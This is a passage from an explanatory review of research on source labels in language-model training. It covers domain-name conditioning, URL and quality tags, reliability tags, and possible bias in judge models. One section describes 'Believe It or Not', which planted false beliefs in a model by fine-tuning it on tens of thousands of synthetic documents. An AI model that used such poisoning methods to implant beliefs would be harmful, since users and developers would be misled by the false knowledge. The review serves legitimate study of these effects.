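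The final phase without labels was necessary. A model trained with a domain name on every document until the end scored 50.3% when the test left the name out, more than five points below the standard model. This matters for label swaps because the blind condition, which has no label, is unfamiliar input for a model trained only on labeled documents.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for every document from a given site. The model still scored 56.7%. The saving in data therefore doesn't depend on what the names mean, as long as the labels show which documents belong together. With broader groups, labeled only by the ending of the domain, such as "org", the score was lower, at 56.2%.

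### Choosing a domain name at test time

A model trained with domain names can also take one in the prompt. Gao and colleagues put different names in front of the questions in four of the benchmarks and gave no worked examples. The table shows the MeCo model's accuracy in percent:

| Name before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
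| 4chan (anonymous forum) | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster (trivia site) | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The gap between Fact Monster and 4chan reached 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA. A site's name has no bearing on the right answer to any of these questions, so this is a label effect. Other researchers have measured this kind of effect as a fault, but here it is put to use. It fits the idea that the model predicts how a page from that site would continue. Most of the gap came from Fact Monster's gains, though, and 4chan's losses on the last two benchmarks are small enough to be due to chance.

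An invented site name can also help. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable name for each of the ten benchmarks, such as "factquizmaster.com", and used it with five worked examples. The MeCo model's average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the standard model's hardly changed (55.7% to 55.8%). Most of these names did not appear in the MeCo model's training data, so it must have relied on the words in them.

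In the last test, each model wrote 4,096 short texts, either from an empty prompt or from one containing Wikipedia's domain name, and a classifier scored the texts for toxicity (offensive language). The domain name lowered both models' scores, but it lowered the MeCo model's more. The standard model was trained on documents without source labels, so it presumably learned about Wikipedia from links and mentions in ordinary pages, which no developer removes.

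### Which labels speed up training

Two papers from the Swiss university EPFL seem to disagree about which labels work. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi concluded in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025) that only web addresses speed up training. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A model trained with the full address before each page needed 60 billion tokens to match the standard model trained on all 100 billion. Neither a quality score nor a label for topic and format made a noticeable difference.

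In November, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, repeated the experiment with more detailed versions of the labels that had failed. The averages below cover nine benchmarks, in percent:

| Label in front of each document | Possible values | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 |
| Full web address | one per page | 47.7 |
| Quality score, rounded | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | at least ten times as many | 47.3 |
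| Topic and format from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | unlimited | 47.3 |

The detailed quality score worked, and so did topics that another language model had described in its own words. The rounded score gave the model very little information because the researchers had kept only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5, so every page carried a 3, a 4 or a 5. The two papers therefore agree on the facts, but the conclusion from May was broader than the labels tested could support. Gao and colleagues had also found that two- or three-word topics written by a model helped about as much as domain names.

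These gains are again a point or less. The scores that beat the standard model are averages of three training runs, but the standard model's scores are identical to those published in May, so they seem to come from a single run.

Combining two useful labels, the address and the detailed quality score, was no better than using one. The model with both learned faster at first, but by the end it did about as well as a model without labels. Fan and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the MeCo result in May. Their version scored 46.7%, the same as standard training. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software could explain this.

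Part of the benefit of including a web address may have little to do with the source. The end of the address often summarises the page, so a model can predict some of the page's opening words by copying from the address. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is why training loss can fall quickly without an equal gain on benchmarks.

A label that does nothing for training can still change the output. The fixed list of topics and formats brought no gain in May, but when the researchers put a suitable topic in front of the test questions, the score of the model trained with it rose from 46.7% to 47.5%. They also had a way to strengthen the effect. For every possible next word, they computed

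logit = logit without label + γ × (logit with label − logit without label).

The term in brackets is the label's effect on that word. Setting γ to 0 removes the effect, and setting it to 1 leaves it unchanged. The researchers used 1.5 to exaggerate it, so a "history" label that would normally raise a word's logit by 2 raises it by 3.

### When labels in training do harm

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used an artificial language in which they knew exactly what each label meant. Five two-way choices determined the grammar of each sequence, which gave 32 possible grammars. The label revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. When a model was trained with labels, half of its sequences had a label and the other half had blank tokens instead.

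At test time, the models saw the beginning of a sequence without a label and had to complete it. The table gives the percentage of grammatical results:

| Choices revealed by the training label | 5 tokens shown | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Given five tokens, the model trained on complete labels never produced a grammatical sequence, while the model trained without labels did so 81% of the time. When the models were given 25 tokens or more, the labels did no harm and sometimes helped.

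To find the reason, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal states. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models that had trained with three or five choices in the label. Those models hadn't learned to recognise a grammar from a few tokens, probably because they could so often get it from the label. By 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared.

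A real domain name narrows down a page's content much less than these labels narrow down a sequence, so a collapse to zero is unlikely outside the laboratory. In May, however, Fan and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern. Their model trained with addresses beat the standard model by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 when it contained none.

### A released model and a test with locations

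At least one large released model was trained on documents with source labels. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. Every training example began with a readable line giving the type of content (such as code, book, paper or web page), the language, the subject area and the source.

For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both this line and the document. After that, it still read the line but was trained to predict only the document, because StepFun assumed it had already learned to use the line. Gao and colleagues had not trained their models to predict the label because doing so slightly lowered benchmark scores in their early trials. StepFun's account of the labels includes no comparison with a model trained without them, so it shows that a developer considered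 the method worth using at scale, but not how much the method contributed.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used labels for a purpose where they are plainly relevant. The right answer to "Which agency releases census numbers?" depends on the country. The researchers trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without each article's address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 such questions, each time for two countries with different answers, and counted how often the model's ranking of the two answers followed the country in the prompt:

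| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Both columns come from prompts that named the country. Without the country, the two prompts in a pair are identical, so the rate has to be zero. Training with labels added 2.8 points to the larger model's rate, but the version trained without them already switched in 21.4% of pairs, so most of the ability to use this label came from ordinary text. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the gains of two or three points could partly reflect random variation between training runs.

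The web address alone gave most of the benefit in predicting news text, perhaps because it often contains a country code or a regional newspaper's name. When the researchers left a whole continent's articles out of the training data, the model predicted that continent's news less well, with or without labels.

### Tags that mark a reliable source

In all these experiments, the label helped a model predict the document that followed it. A label could also affect how much a model learns from a document, so the model might later repeat one source's claims more readily than another's. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of this from fine-tuning Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

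The dataset contained facts about 4,000 famous people, with most of the names replaced by random aliases such as "xyz". Each definition linked an alias to a person and began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. The experiment had two stages.

In the first, the model trained on definitions of aliases and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about those aliases. Definitions with the first tag were always right, so if one said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" were true of Cleopatra. The second tag marked definitions that were always wrong. If one of these said that "abc" was Socrates, none of the answers about "abc" were true of Socrates. No document stated that the first tag was reliable, so the model could learn this only by connecting the definitions with the answers in other documents.

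In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, again with one tag or the other, but without any questions. The researchers then asked about these aliases without a tag, and the model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. For instance, if a definition with the unreliable tag had introduced "qwe" as Marie Curie, the model might give the occupation of "qwe" as "king" instead of "scientist". Since the tags were arbitrary strings, the difference must come from what the model had learned in the first stage.

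The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. It was greater in larger models and when the tags predicted reliability more closely. In versions where each tag was right only some of the time but the first was usually reliable, the model absorbed the false definitions that carried the first tag more than the true ones that carried the second.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to favour definitions with the reliable tag. In the second stage, some definitions carried a third tag that was new to the model. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. They have no explanation for this. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to discount an unreliable source than that it learns to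 favour a reliable one.

### False facts from credible and anonymous sources

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same effect with realistic signs of credibility and found almost none. The researchers mainly wanted to teach models false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents written as if it were true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

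They then rewrote the documents in several ways. One version credited well-known people and institutions, another credited plausible invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The model learned the false facts equally well from all three. Only a version in everyday language without technical terms weakened the model's belief in them, and only on some tests. That version was also more generic, so its less authoritative tone may not be the cause.

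The contrast with the random tags has at least two possible explanations. First, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model many examples in which the tag showed who was right. Nothing in the cake documents showed that a famous institute was a better guide to baking than an unnamed one, and all 40,000 documents agreed. Second, the number of documents may have hidden a difference between sources. The false beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so a test with a few thousand would have been more sensitive to the source.

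Slocum and colleagues warned a model fine-tuned on false facts that its recent training had included something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. Its belief in the false facts fell only slightly. The same warning greatly reduced belief when the false fact had come from the prompt instead of from training.

Beliefs that contradict basic science were less stable. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, instead of the real inverse square law, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the false law and asked what was wrong, it identified the error.

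A label meant to make a model cautious about a source therefore works very differently in training data than in a prompt. A label in the prompt is available beside the claim when the model answers, whereas one in the training data can help only if it has already changed what the model learned.

### From training data to a biased judge

These experiments help explain why labels in a prompt change a model's output. Information about a text's source helps a model predict the text. The standard model's response to Wikipedia's name and the *MAPLE* results both suggest that a model can learn about sources without special labels. Ordinary web pages already contain source information such as bylines, dates and links to other sites.

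Training on such documents might also bias a model that judges written work, but this is conjecture. A judge model gives a mark by predicting a token, so if text on the web praises famous authors more often than unknown ones, a famous name in the prompt could make a high mark more probable, even when the prompt includes the whole work. The association alone would be enough, as it was in *Source Preference in the Wild*, where small models learned to prefer an invented shop.

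Pre-training probably isn't the full explanation. Except for StepFun's, the models trained with source labels had at most 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues did not study how later training changes the effect. Commercial judges have gone through extensive post-training, which *It's the humans, not the data* found to be the main origin of models' preferences between countries. Learned associations also can't account for changes that have no consistent direction, such as those caused by the current date or a string of pseudo-words.

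None of these studies traces a bias in a commercial model to particular documents. A controlled experiment could at least show whether such a link is possible. Researchers would train two models on the same articles, but swap the names of two newspapers throughout one model's copy, in both the source labels and the text. If each model then preferred the newspaper named as the source of the better articles in its own training data, the preference would have come from the data and not from the name itself. Giving both models the same post-training would show whether the preference remains afterwards. A university could afford the initial training, since Mukherjee and colleagues trained each of their 1-billion-parameter models in about five days on four graphics processors. A model that small would judge essays poorly, but researchers could still use its token probabilities to measure which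 newspaper it favoured.
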